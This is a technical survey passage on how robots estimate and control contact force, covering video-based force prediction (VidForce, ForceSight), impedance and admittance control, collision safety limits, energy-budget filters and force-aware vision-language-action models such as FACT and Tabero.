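In *VidForce*, Mohiuddin, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot opening a drawer. They modelled the drawer on a real one that took 34 to 39 newtons to leave its detent and then only 0.5 to 2 newtons along its 28 centimetres of travel. When the robot kept pulling at the peak force, the empty 4-kilogram drawer hit its end stop with 1.14 joules. It would have hit with nearly 10 joules if the controller had not held it back when it ran ahead of its planned position. The same pull made loose cans and boxes in the drawer slide 8 centimetres.

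A force that rose for the detent and then fell opened the drawer without impact. The same forces applied in a shuffled order also opened the drawer, but it hit the stop. A constant pull at the average force was too weak to open it. A robot therefore needs to know how the force should change during the movement as well as how large it should be.

### Measurements from homes and showrooms

Charles Kemp's robotics group recorded people using a rigid hook with a force sensor to open 29 doors and 15 drawers in six homes and an office in Atlanta. A kitchen cabinet could open with less than 5 newtons, while a spring-loaded door took about 60. The group's 2013 analysis used 148 slow openings of 26 of the doors. Two people and two robots opening the same door applied very similar forces in the direction of motion. At low speed, then, the force depends mainly on the door rather than on who opens it,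 so a robot can learn from measurements of people.

*Hoi!* (Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of this kind. It contains 3,048 sequences of people operating 381 drawers, doors and other moving parts, recorded mostly in the exhibition area of a furniture store and partly in a university lab and private apartments. People used bare hands, a hand with a camera on the wrist, and two handheld grippers, one of which has a force sensor at its wrist. This sensor can't measure grip force because the two fingers press in opposite directions and their forces cancel out, so the researchers estimate grip force from the current in the gripper's motor.

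Mohiuddin and colleagues list the peak forces in 343 recordings made with this gripper. Some openings count twice, because two cameras filmed them.

| Object and action | Median peak force (N) | Range of the middle 80% (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer, opening | 14.6 | 5.9–26.9 |
| Drawer, closing | 12.5 | 7.4–18.9 |
| Cupboard door, opening | 13.2 | 7.5–21.9 |
| Cupboard door, closing | 7.5 | 4.8–13.8 |
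| Refrigerator door, opening | 41.8 | 39.5–54.5 |
| Refrigerator door, closing | 24.6 | 14.6–25.0 |
| Oven door, opening | 48.6 | 31.0–68.8 |
| Oven door, closing | 29.3 | 18.9–46.9 |

These figures describe the force people applied, which may be more than the drawers required. The sensor also picks up sideways pushes that don't help open the drawer, and faster openings produced higher peaks. If the figures were the minimum needed, a robot that pulled every drawer with the median force would fail to open about half of them. Drawers in a furniture store are probably newer and emptier than those in homes, so the real spread may be wider. The table has no category for room doors, the running example here.

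### Estimating the force before touching

Before a robot first pulls an unfamiliar drawer, it needs to estimate how much force to use. *ForceSight* (2023) presents an early system that does this with a neural network. The network takes one image with depth information from a camera on the robot's gripper, along with an instruction such as "open the drawer", and predicts where the gripper should go and what force it should apply there. The robot succeeded in 81% of attempts at grasping, opening drawers and handing over objects in places it had not seen. In a separate experiment, ignoring the predicted forces cut the success rate from 90% to 45%.

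These results show that even rough force goals are useful, but the predictions were less accurate for heavier furniture. Engelbracht and colleagues found that the typical error rose from 0.40 newtons on ForceSight's own data to 2.57 newtons on Hoi!. It was worst in an office with magnetic drawers and a kitchen with a refrigerator and an oven. When Mohiuddin and colleagues scored only the peak of each interaction, the average error was 12.3 newtons, because the model predicted low forces for nearly everything. The two scores probably differ because most moments in an opening need little force, so averaging the error over all of them hides the mistake at the latch.

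VidForce, which Mohiuddin and colleagues presented in November 2026, estimates the force from a video of someone else operating the object. It works as follows:

1. The system takes 32 frames from a fixed camera, showing a person or a gripper opening or closing something. A user can click on the point of contact and name the action, or a vision-language model can supply both.
2. Three existing models extract how points in the image move, how far away they are, and what the object is. Another network combines the results.
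3. The system compares this description with ten learned force prototypes. Each consists of a force level and a typical curve over time, such as a high peak followed by a quick drop.
4. It mixes the prototypes according to how well they fit, then adjusts the mixture to the particular video. This adjustment can at most double or halve the peak.
5. A final network corrects the predicted path and force together. The output is a path of 16 points, a peak force, and a force profile of 32 values from the start of the movement to its end.

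For the mixing step, write *F*<sub>*k*</sub> for the force level of prototype *k* and *π*<sub>*k*</sub> for its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The starting estimate of the peak is

log *F* = Σ *π*<sub>*k*</sub> log *F*<sub>*k*</sub>

An equal mixture of a 10-newton and a 40-newton prototype gives their geometric mean, 20 newtons, rather than their arithmetic mean, 25. The prototypes group interactions by effort, so a stiff drawer and a light refrigerator door can share a prototype. This helps when measurements are scarce, and VidForce had only 295 training recordings with measured forces.

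Videos of bare hands contain no force measurements, so during training the researchers paired each one, where possible, with a gripper recording of the same action on the same object and used the gripper's force as the target. The output is therefore an estimate of the force a robot's gripper would apply, not the force the person in the video applied.

### What an error of five newtons means

Mohiuddin and colleagues tested VidForce on a living room that was absent from training and on new objects in familiar rooms. Over 48 gripper recordings, its predictions of peak force were off by 4.81 newtons on average. The average error was 6.85 newtons for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5, which was given eight frames, and 6.09 newtons for a lookup that used no video, only the average training force for each object's type and action.

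| Object (recordings) | Measured peak (N) | VidForce error (N) | Lookup error (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer (20) | 14.7 | 4.54 | 3.30 |
| Cupboard door (18) | 8.1 | 4.26 | 4.85 |
| Refrigerator door (4) | 32.6 | 6.05 | 6.69 |
| Oven door (3) | 69.4 | 11.30 | 25.28 |

The lookup was better than VidForce for drawers. Most of VidForce's overall advantage comes from a few heavy or unusual objects, so the headline figure overstates the evidence for it. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) includes a similar check in its tests on robot recordings of more than 140 tasks, using a baseline that predicts each task's average force without using any video.

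An error of 4.5 newtons is about a third of the force a light drawer requires. An underestimate does little harm, because at the stiffness the researchers used in their robot trials, 60 newtons per metre, the arm makes up the missing 4.5 newtons once the hand lags 7.5 centimetres behind its planned position.

Overestimating the force is more of a concern. Six identical-looking drawers in the test living room's sideboard took between 9.6 and 14.4 newtons to open. VidForce overestimated all six, predicting 16.4 to 19.1 newtons, with an average error of 5.8 newtons. If a robot pulled a 4-kilogram drawer with that much excess force for 28 centimetres, the drawer would reach its stop at 0.9 metres per second with 1.6 joules of energy, over three times the 0.49 joules that Mohiuddin and colleagues take as the limit for a blow to a hand.

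The profile gives some protection against this, because the predicted force drops after the peak. In simulated copies of the 48 recordings, no drawer or door driven by the predicted profile hit its stop with more than 0.49 joules. A constant pull at the predicted peak force exceeded that energy in 12% of cases.

For heavy doors, by contrast, VidForce predicted too little force, about 58 newtons for oven doors that had taken 69. This error is smaller in percentage terms than the one for drawers, but the arm would have to lag 19 centimetres to make up the shortfall. In the simulation, the oven doors stalled because the robot followed the force profile on a fixed schedule and reached the low-force part while the door was still shut. When the profile advanced only as the door or drawer moved, the share of completed movements rose from 83% to 96%, and the oven doors opened.

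Nobody has reported a comparable test on a room door, but the earlier formula can estimate the effect of excess force. A steady excess of 4.81 newtons at the edge of the 20-kilogram door, held through a quarter turn, adds 6 joules and brings the edge to about 1.3 metres per second. That could slam the door, although the same error would hardly matter on a kitchen drawer.

### The trials with Spot

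The researchers also tried VidForce on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Spot filmed a person opening a drawer and an oven door and then copied the movement. For each object, the researchers compared following the predicted path with no added force, with a constant force, and with the predicted force profile.

The robot opened the drawer using the path alone, even with a 5-kilogram load, so it didn't need a force prediction. It opened the oven door in 8 of 9 attempts with the force profile and in none of 9 with a constant 20 newtons. This comparison overstates the profile's advantage, because the door needed more than 20 newtons to open. Raising the constant force in steps gave a more useful comparison. At 40 newtons the gripper got stuck, at 50 the door opened but fell shut again, and at 60 the door opened with the gripper moving at 91 centimetres per second near the end. With the profile,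 the gripper ended at 18 centimetres per second. The 60-newton result comes from a single run, but it is consistent with the physics of a door that suddenly comes free.

VidForce is less accurate on videos of people, which it was designed to learn from. The 4.81-newton error comes from videos of the measuring gripper. On videos of bare hands, its predictions differed from the gripper's measurements by 10.6 newtons on average, while GPT-5.5's differed by about 8. Part of this error may be unavoidable, because the person and the gripper moved at different speeds and the videos didn't show the movement that produced the measurement.

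Mohiuddin and colleagues also tested VidForce on phone videos, comparing its predictions with readings from a luggage scale. It estimated 43 newtons for an oven door that needed 47, 38 for a dishwasher door that needed 49, and 34 for a refrigerator door that needed 26. The system also sometimes misclassified closing the refrigerator as opening it, which raised the predicted force, so a robot that used this estimate would shut the door harder than necessary.

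VidForce also needs to watch somebody use the object first. ForceSight doesn't, but a single picture can't reveal a worn slide or a strong magnet. Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Physical Interaction* that once a robot makes contact, the most useful information often comes from force and touch instead of vision. An estimate made beforehand can set the strength of the first pull, but the arm still has to adjust if the drawer is lighter or stiffer than expected.

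## How controllers make a robot give way

No matter how a robot estimates the force a drawer needs, it will sometimes be wrong, and its arm then has to yield. Whether the arm yields depends mostly on the controller. The same policy can send the same target positions to two arms with different controllers, and one will press lightly on a stuck door while the other cracks its panel.

### Stiff position control

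Most industrial robots have a controller that drives the arm to its commanded position as exactly as possible. This works well in free air. But suppose a robot is wiping a table and its camera system estimates that the tabletop is 5 millimetres lower than it is. The commanded position is then inside the wood. If the arm is stiff, say 50,000 newtons per metre, the hand presses on the table with 250 newtons.

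Many position controllers also have an integral term, which adds up the error over time, so the push keeps growing while the hand falls short of its target. Villani and De Schutter (2007), in *Force Control*, write that the force builds up until the motors reach their maximum or something breaks. A more accurate controller and a harder surface both make this more likely.

In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) drove three robots into a force gauge 2,250 times. Even at low speeds, a 22-kilogram KUKA arm with its automatic stops switched off pressed a fixed gauge past its 500-newton measuring limit.

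An integral term can also make an arm unstable when it picks something up. Hogan and Buerger (2005), in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, show that a simple arm of mass *m* stays stable only while

*K*<sub>I</sub> < *bK*<sub>P</sub> / (*m* + *m*<sub>object</sub>)

where *K*<sub>I</sub> is the strength of the integral term, *K*<sub>P</sub> the stiffness and *b* the friction. If a 5-kilogram arm lifts a 5-kilogram pot, the permitted *K*<sub>I</sub> halves, so an arm that was steady with an empty hand may start to oscillate. Most industrial robots are far heavier than anything they carry, which hides the problem. A light household arm has less of that protection.

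### Impedance control

Hogan, in *Impedance Control*, argued in 1985 that controlling position or force alone is inadequate for handling objects. His alternative was to control the relationship between them. The controller makes the hand behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to a moving target:

*F* = *K*(*x*<sub>target</sub> − *x*) + *D*(*v*<sub>target</sub> − *v*)

Here *x* and *v* are the position and speed of the hand, *K* is the stiffness and *D* is the damping. If the hand is held still 2 centimetres from a stationary target, a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre gives a force of 40 newtons, and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre gives 4 newtons.

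In each cycle, several hundred times a second, the controller does the following:

1. It reads the joint angles and works out where the hand is and how fast it is moving.
2. It calculates *F* from the formula.
3. It converts *F* into joint torques with *τ* = *J*ᵀ*F*, where *J* is the matrix that relates joint speeds to hand speed, and adds the torque that holds up the arm's own weight.

This version needs no force sensor. Hogan and Buerger point out that its formula closely resembles that of the PD controller described earlier. Here, though, the designer sets the stiffness low on purpose and doesn't expect the hand to reach its target. To press a sponge onto a table with 10 newtons of force at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the robot puts the target 5 centimetres below the tabletop.

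A real spring and damper can't produce energy. Therefore, if the controller copies them exactly and the target stays still, the arm remains stable against any object that doesn't produce energy either, even if the contact is at the elbow. Real controllers copy them almost exactly, but not perfectly, because they update in steps and the arm bends between the motors and the sensors.

A softer arm is less precise. If the robot picks up a bottle that is half a kilogram heavier than expected, its hand sags by 2.5 centimetres at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, compared with 2.5 millimetres at 2,000. Joint friction causes similar errors. Villani and De Schutter recommend low stiffness in directions where the hand may meet something and high stiffness elsewhere. When opening a door, for example, the arm could be stiff along the arc of the handle but soft towards and away from the hinges, so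 that it doesn't strain them if the robot slightly misjudges their position.

A softer spring stores more energy at the same force, which matters when a stuck object comes free. To pull on a tight door with 60 newtons, an arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre needs a 30-centimetre gap between its target and actual positions, which stores 9 joules. At 2,000 newtons per metre, the gap is 3 centimetres and the stored energy is 0.9 joules. Damping absorbs part of this energy, but a very soft arm can still fling a door open when the latch gives.

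Some controllers change their stiffness during the task. One rule covered by Abu-Dakka and Saveriano (2020), in *Variable impedance control and learning*, is

*k* = *k*<sub>0</sub> + *αe*²

where *k*<sub>0</sub> is a low starting stiffness, *e* is the error in following the planned movement and *α* sets how quickly the stiffness rises. This improves accuracy when friction causes the error. If a person's arm causes it, the same rule makes the robot push harder.

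### Admittance and hybrid control

Impedance control requires motors whose torque the controller can set directly. Many robots accept only position or speed commands, and for these Abu-Dakka and Saveriano describe admittance control as the practical option. *Impedance Control via Generalized Output Regulation* (2026) explains that both methods seek the same relationship between force and motion but implement it in opposite directions. An admittance controller measures the contact force, usually with a sensor at the wrist, and calculates how a mass on a spring and damper would move under that force:

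*Ma* + *Dv* + *K*(*x* − *x*<sub>target</sub>) = *F*<sub>measured</sub>

The controller then commands that motion. If someone pushes the hand with a steady 10 newtons and *K* is 200 newtons per metre, the hand settles 5 centimetres away. The arm itself remains stiff, so it follows its path accurately in free air. However, it yields only to forces that the sensor detects, and a wrist sensor does not detect a child leaning on the elbow.

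Force feedback can also make a robot unstable on hard surfaces. Hogan and Buerger give the example of a slightly flexible arm that is stable on its own but oscillates with growing force when it touches a sufficiently stiff spring.

Hybrid force-position control regulates force in some directions and position in others. A robot wiping a table, for instance, might control force downwards, at 10 newtons, and position across the surface. It can't choose both in the same direction, because once it has set the force, the table determines how far the hand goes. Villani and De Schutter note that this method needs an explicit model of the task, including which directions the surface blocks. If the cloth slips off the edge of the table, the 10-newton force will accelerate a hand with an effective mass of 2 kilograms to 1 metre per second in a fifth of a second, unless something else limits its speed.

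| Method | Measures | Commands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff position control | Position | Whatever torque closes the gap | A small error produces a large force |
| Impedance control | Position and speed | Force, through motor torques | Sags under unexpected loads |
| Admittance control | Force, as well as position | Position or speed | Can oscillate against hard surfaces |
| Hybrid control | Force and position | Force in some directions, motion in others | Needs to know where the surface is |

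### The first instant of an impact

A soft controller does little to reduce the first force peak in a collision, which depends mainly on the arm's speed and effective mass. In the earlier example, a 10-kilogram arm hit a chest at 0.63 metres per second, and the force reached 280 newtons after about 0.03 seconds. The controller's target position can move at most 2 centimetres ahead of the hand in that time, so its spring adds no more than about 40 newtons at a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, and 4 newtons at 200. The rest of the force comes from the arm's moving mass. Stiffness matters much more after the peak, when it determines how hard the arm keeps pressing.

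Experiments support this. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) tested a robot with several jointed legs driving one platform. The robot's controller changed stiffness when it detected contact, and the force curves for soft and stiff settings separated only at 15 to 18 milliseconds. According to *Reacting to Contact* (2022), a controller also adds to the force until the robot detects the collision, because it is still acting to maintain the arm's speed.

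A faster reaction can reduce the force of a collision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexArc*, fitted a Unitree G1 humanoid with patches of pressure-sensitive fabric and gave it a withdrawal reflex that bypasses the learned policy. The system detects a contact within 5 milliseconds, calculates a whole-body posture that pulls the struck part away while keeping the robot balanced, and sends it to the motors within 10 milliseconds of contact. In a test, the robot swung its arm down onto a box fitted with a force sensor. The first peak in force was 14.25 newtons with the reflex and 21.64 newtons when the researchers delayed the same reflex by 20 milliseconds. The impulse, which is the force added up over time, was less than half as large without the delay.

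The 20 milliseconds is the time between updates for a policy that updates 50 times a second. A contact would wait at most that long for the next update, so the average benefit may be smaller. A policy trained to follow a planned movement also treats the withdrawal as an error and pushes the arm back. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtract the reflex from the joint positions that the policy receives, add it back to the commands, and train the policy to act as though no reflex had happened. The average withdrawal was 11.1 centimetres with these measures and 6.7 centimetres without them.

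Even this reflex would be too slow for some collisions. With ISO's values for the skull, an unpadded 10-kilogram arm reaches its peak force after about 7 milliseconds. Padding delays the peak, which gives the reflex time to work.

Software can't do much to make the arm seem lighter either. Feeding back the measured force reduces the apparent mass to *m*/(1 + *K*<sub>f</sub>), where *K*<sub>f</sub> is the strength of the feedback. Hogan and Buerger show that above *K*<sub>f</sub> = 1, an arm with any realistic flexibility can become unstable on contact, so in practice the apparent mass can be reduced only by about half. They recommend building hardware that yields easily and using a simple controller.

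### Lighter arms, padding and motors that yield

In the collision model, the force on a trapped body part grows with the square root of the robot's effective mass, so an arm with a quarter of that mass produces half the peak force at the same speed. Light arms tend to be weak, though. ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot designed to work near people, can carry only half a kilogram per arm, less than a full kettle. The KUKA arm in Svarny and colleagues' tests weighs 22 kilograms and can carry 7.

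Those tests also measured the effect of padding, using airtight cushions that contain pressure sensors and compress by up to 16 millimetres. When the gauge could slide away, the padding alone reduced the peak force by about 40%. When the gauge was fixed, as a hand against a wall would be, the padding reduced the peak force from a UR10e arm by an average of only 6%. Svarny and colleagues suggest that soft padding can delay the robot's own collision detection, because the arm has to compress the cushion before its joint sensors register the contact. A set of pads cost between €9,000 and €16,000, depending on the robot, and added 1.8 kilograms to the UR10e.

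The same data show the limits of describing a robot by its effective mass. Svarny and colleagues calculated the mass that would have produced the measured impulse. For the UR10e in some slow collisions, they got 60 kilograms instead of the expected 12.5. They suspect that the arm's dynamics and the controller's behaviour after contact also contribute to the impulse. Some errors were on the safe side, since in some settings a robot could move at four times the speed ISO's formula allows and still meet ISO's force limits. The researchers recommend measuring each installation on site, but a household robot's maker can't do that for every kitchen.

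How easily a robot gives way also depends on its motors. A conventional robot joint has a small, fast motor behind a gearbox with a high reduction ratio. The gearbox multiplies the motor's torque by the ratio, but it multiplies the motor's rotational inertia, as felt from outside, by the ratio squared. At 100:1, the spinning part of the motor resists a push 10,000 times as much as it would without gears, so someone pushing on the arm can hardly turn the joint.

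Engineers call a joint backdrivable if an outside push can turn it easily. Toyota's *Changing the Future Through Gentle Touch* reports that an earlier household robot, the HSR, sometimes damaged its own arm when it was slightly out of position while grasping something. For its successor, ELEY, Toshihide Yamada's team used gear ratios of 10:1 or less in every joint. An early prototype could press a cup against the floor and open a door by its handle while yielding to the resulting forces.

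However, a motor with a 10:1 gearbox needs ten times the torque of one with a 100:1 gearbox to lift the same load. Such a motor is larger and has more inertia, which offsets part of the benefit of the lower ratio. Toyota's prototype also had trouble reaching its target positions accurately, so the team replaced its wire and belt drives. Yamada still lists repeatability and reliability over long hours as areas where ELEY trails the world's best.

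Villani and De Schutter advise some physical give even in an actively controlled robot, because a spring or cushion reacts immediately, whereas feedback can act only after an error has occurred.

### Limits outside the policy

A learned policy can produce a bad command in a situation unlike its training, so many designs place a separate program, called a filter, between the policy and the motors to check each command. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reviews many of these filters. The better ones change an unsafe command as little as possible instead of stopping the robot.

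The simplest limit is a force cut-off, which stops the arm when the measured force passes a threshold. The cut-off keeps the force from building up indefinitely, which happened in the KUKA tests with the stops disabled, but it often acts too late to reduce the first peak. The UR10e has a setting that lowers its force limit from 250 to 120 newtons and tightens its limits on power, momentum and stopping time. Without padding, this setting reduced peak forces against a fixed gauge by only 7% on average.

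An energy budget works before contact by limiting the kinetic energy ½*mv*² that the arm may carry. Engineers can enforce it with a control barrier function, which is a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For an energy budget,

*h* = *E*<sub>max</sub> − ½*mv*²

and the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

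where *α* is a positive constant. Far from the limit, *h* is large and the arm may speed up quickly. As *h* shrinks, the permitted acceleration shrinks too, and at the limit the arm may not gain any energy at all. If the robot starts inside the safe set and the model is accurate, it stays there whatever the policy commands.

But the guarantee covers only the quantity in *h*. Contact force is harder to limit this way than speed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the equations change abruptly when a hand goes from free motion to impact, sticking or sliding, so a single barrier function often stops being valid.

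### ContactRL: taking objects from a person's palm

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined a learned policy with an energy budget. A small UR3e arm with a two-fingered gripper had to take items such as a screw or a cube from someone's open palm, where some contact with the skin is hard to avoid.

The policy learned in simulation through reinforcement learning. Its reward included a bonus of 500 for reaching the object and a term equal to 50 − *F*, where *F* is the force on the hand in newtons. The researchers used 50 newtons as their limit for discomfort. Other terms affected smoothness and step size. When the reward covered only reaching, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded 50 newtons. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%, and using the full reward reduced it to 0.2%. The final policy succeeded in about 87% of attempts, compared with 56% and 33% for two established methods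 of learning under constraints.

On the real robot, the researchers added a filter that scales down any movement carrying more than 0.30 joules. Twelve healthy people took part in 360 handovers, with five objects in two positions. The force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 newtons in 95% of them.

These contacts are gentle, but the filter probably contributed little to that. Mulkana and colleagues say that the energy limit keeps the force under 50 newtons. They use a mass of 0.93 kilograms, for which 0.30 joules corresponds to 0.8 metres per second. In ISO's collision model, an object with that mass and speed would hit a free hand with about 130 newtons and a trapped one with about 210. The actual effective mass of an arm and gripper is also likely to be higher. The low forces must therefore have come mostly from a slow approach and from the participants' behaviour.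 The researchers had asked them to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to complete the pickup.

The robot needed that help because its reaches were often off target. In a separate test of 30 reaches, half ended at least a centimetre away, partly because the filter suppressed small corrections near the end. The real arm was not compared with and without the filter, and nobody snatched a hand away or closed it around the gripper, as a child might.

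### Pushing an object that somebody may hold back

An energy budget can also cover the energy stored in the controller's virtual spring. Suppose a robot is pushing a box across a table and someone puts a hand in front of it. The target keeps moving, so the spring stretches and the force rises, even if the stiffness is low. In *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation*, Cufino, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) prevent this with an energy tank, which tracks how much energy the controller may use.

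Damping removes energy from the movement, and the controller adds that amount to the tank, up to a maximum. Moving the target further ahead of the tool against resistance draws energy out. When the tank reaches its minimum and the next command would draw more, the filter makes the target move at the same speed as the tool. The gap between them stops growing, so the force stops growing too. The planner also pauses, so the robot doesn't rush to catch up afterwards.

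In a simulation with a half-kilogram steel box, an obstacle blocked the path for a little over a second. The tank reached its minimum 0.08 seconds after contact, and the force levelled off. Without the tank, the force kept rising until the obstacle disappeared.

The researchers then had a YuMi robot push a 474-gram rack of test tubes. The robot's stiffness was set to 300 newtons per metre, so its push grew by 3 newtons for each extra centimetre between the arm's actual and target positions. A person held the rack back once on each of two paths. The robot stopped increasing its push after 0.20 seconds on the straight path and 0.47 seconds on the curved one, and resumed 0.07 seconds after the person let go.

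Only those two runs involved a real person. Another 216 runs on a KUKA arm varied the table surface, the weight of the rack, the path and the speed, but nobody interfered and the tank was not part of the test. The average position error was 1.65 centimetres, and accuracy fell below the researchers' own standard at 7.8 centimetres per second, which is very slow for housework. The tank also relies on a predicted pushing force instead of a measured one. Because the tank holds the force steady without releasing it, a trapped finger would stay under pressure until the robot did something else.

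### What a fixed limit cannot settle

A single force limit can't suit every contact in a home. ISO's sustained limit for the face is 65 newtons. In the recordings of people opening furniture, about a tenth of oven doors took more than that. Halving the limit to protect a frail person or a child would leave a robot unable to open more than nine in ten of the refrigerator doors, unless the people recorded were pulling much harder than they needed to. A low limit wouldn't prevent slamming either, as the earlier door example showed.

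Stopping isn't always safe. When the pads on the UR10e triggered an emergency stop, the peak force against a fixed gauge fell by an average of 56%, the largest reduction of any setting. But the stop held the joints in place, so the arm kept pressing on the gauge instead of bouncing back. That clamping force stayed below ISO's 140-newton limit for a hand, but a person might still be unable to get free. A gentler stop, which left the motors powered, let the arm bounce back but reduced the peak by only 10%.

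A gripper that opens when the power fails releases a trapped finger but also drops a pan of hot oil, while one that stays locked keeps hold of either. A withdrawal reflex can also spill whatever the hand is carrying.

All these controllers work with positions, speeds and forces, so they treat 20 newtons of resistance the same way whether a drawer is sticking or a child's arm is behind it. Zhang and colleagues suggest converting spoken rules, such as a limit of 5 newtons on a cable, into constraints for the filter. The filter could then enforce the limit, but another part of the robot would have to recognise the cable and choose the limit for the situation.

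## How robots learn how hard to push and grip

A controller can hold a push at 10 newtons, but something has to choose 10 rather than 2 or 40. For a single chore, an engineer can set the number by hand. A general-purpose robot does too many chores for that, so its policy has to learn suitable forces from training data, but most VLAs learn from data with hardly any force measurements.

### What the recordings leave out

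Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues (2026), in *ForceVLA2*, point out that Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings from 22 robots, includes force measurements in only some of its datasets. The instructions name an action, such as "pick up the cup", but rarely specify how firmly to do it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, therefore call standard vision-language-action models "force-blind".

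Recordings contain even less about the gripper. As Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tabero*, most open-source datasets reduce the gripper to two commands, open and close. After a close command, the fingers move together until the object stops them, and the squeeze then depends on the gripper's own controller:

*F* ≈ *K* × *δ*

Here *K* is the gripper's stiffness and *δ* is how far the object keeps the fingers from their target. The gripper therefore squeezes a wide object harder than a narrow one, regardless of which is more fragile. When Wu and colleagues replayed recordings of this kind in simulation, the average grip force on ten grocery items ranged from 23 to 90 newtons. These figures add the force from both fingers, so 90 newtons means 45 from each side.

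Storing the exact finger opening instead of "open" or "close" still doesn't record how hard the fingers squeeze. While they hold a carton 6 centimetres wide, the opening is about 6 centimetres whether they squeeze with 3 newtons or 30. A policy that copies the recorded opening will bring the fingers to the carton's surface and hardly press. Similarly, when a demonstrator pushes a sponge against a table, the hand's recorded height is the height of the tabletop, however hard they push.

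The demonstrators may not know the force either. Someone who steers a robot with a virtual-reality headset usually feels nothing when the gripper touches an object and has to judge the force by eye. Some recent projects use devices that push back on the operator's hand. Li and colleagues recorded their demonstrations with such a device and also stored readings from a force sensor on the robot's arm.

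### Precision failures and force failures

Missing force data explains only part of why VLAs struggle with contact. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) reports almost 2,500 trials on a robot arm with a force sensor at its wrist. The arm had to insert a power plug and a USB connector, press a button until it locked, wipe a whiteboard and push a key into a lock. The researchers used keys of different lengths that looked the same, so that the robot could not tell by sight when to stop.

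A robot's failures in handling objects include precision failures and force failures. In a precision failure, the robot can't make the tiny correction it needs. For example, a plug that is a fraction of a millimetre out of line presses on the rim of the socket, and the force builds up. In a force failure, the robot lines things up correctly but doesn't respond to the force it measures, so it might leave the plug half inserted or keep pushing a key that has already reached its stop.

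The researchers trace precision failures partly to the way developers train models such as π0.5. These models produce a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps. In training, the developers mix a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ε*,

*a*<sub>*τ*</sub> = (1 − *τ*)*a* + *τε*

and train the network to recover the movement. When *τ* is close to 1, the input is nearly all noise and the network learns the rough direction. When *τ* is close to 0, only the fine details are left to correct. The usual training schedule spends little time on low values of *τ*. Yet during contact, the robot's movements shrink almost to nothing, so the fine details are all that matters. Parés-Morlans and colleagues changed the schedule to sample values below 0.2 six times as often. This requires no force sensor and no extra data.

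Fixing force failures required changing the model, because force readings are close to zero most of the time and a network that receives them alongside camera images can easily learn to ignore them. The researchers' design, FACT, feeds the last two seconds of force readings to the part of the model that generates movements. It also uses the latest reading to adjust how strongly each layer of that part responds, and trains the force components only on moments of contact.

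The table gives success rates over 40 attempts per task. The researchers rebuilt ForceVLA and TA-VLA, two earlier designs with force input, on π0.5 for a fair comparison.

| Method | Plug | USB | Button | Whiteboard | Key | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no force input | 30% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 15% | 39% |
| TA-VLA | 30% | 25% | 20% | 97.5% | 15% | 37.5% |
| ForceVLA | 32.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% | 40.5% |
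| π0.5 with the new schedule | 50% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 56% |
| FACT (new schedule and force input) | 57.5% | 47.5% | 75% | 90% | 60% | 66% |

FACT's average is 27 points higher than plain π0.5's. The schedule alone added 17 of those points, and force input added the other 10, mostly on the button and the key. Plain π0.5 never failed on the whiteboard, because the compliant controller kept the eraser against the board without help from the policy.

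A robot can have a force sensor and a policy that does not use it. The two older designs did no better on average than a model without force input. To check whether the designs used the force readings, the researchers retrained each one with random numbers instead and tested it on the plug, the button and the key. TA-VLA did not get significantly worse on any of them, and ForceVLA got worse only on the key. FACT fell from 60% to 5% on the key and from 75% to 17.5% on the button.

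### How Tabero teaches a robot to grip gently

Parés-Morlans and colleagues counted completed tasks, so a plug that went in roughly scored the same as one that went in smoothly. Wu and colleagues, from Nvidia and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), wanted a robot that would vary its force on request, and a way to measure whether it did. They presented Tabero in May 2026. As recordings with forces are scarce, they produced their own in simulation:

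1. They took existing demonstrations from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks, and replayed them in Nvidia's simulator with touch sensors in the gripper's fingertips.
2. They replayed the tasks with the gripper at full strength, a quarter and a tenth, by setting its stiffness to 2,000, 500 or 200 newtons per metre.
3. They kept only the replays that still completed the task.
4. They added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for full-strength replays, and "gently" or "softly" to the others.
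5. They stored the images, touch signals, fingertip forces and exact finger opening 20 times a second.

The result is a set of near-identical demonstrations that differ in grip force and in one word of the instruction. The model that learns from them is based on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. It predicts the hand's next positions, the finger opening and the force at each fingertip together, and training reduces the combined error:

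loss = average of *w*<sub>*d*</sub> *e*<sub>*d*</sub>²

where *e*<sub>*d*</sub> is the error in output *d*. The weight *w*<sub>*d*</sub> is 1 for positions and 0.1 for forces.

A fixed controller then tracks both the positions and the forces, using a form of the admittance control described in the previous section. It moves the fingers in proportion to the difference between the measured grip force and the target, closing them if the grip is too weak and opening them if it is too strong. The target is 1.6 times the force that the policy predicted, probably because this kind of feedback tends to settle short of its goal. Wu and colleagues found that accurate tracking needed both the feedback and the raised target. The arm has a similar correction for its pushes, but the researchers tested only the grip because the pushes were small in the chosen tasks.

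Tabero scores each attempt on success and on four measures of force:

- average grip force while the gripper holds something
- peak grip force, the mean of the highest 5% of readings
- average applied force, the net push on the object rather than the squeeze
- peak applied force, again the mean of the highest 5%

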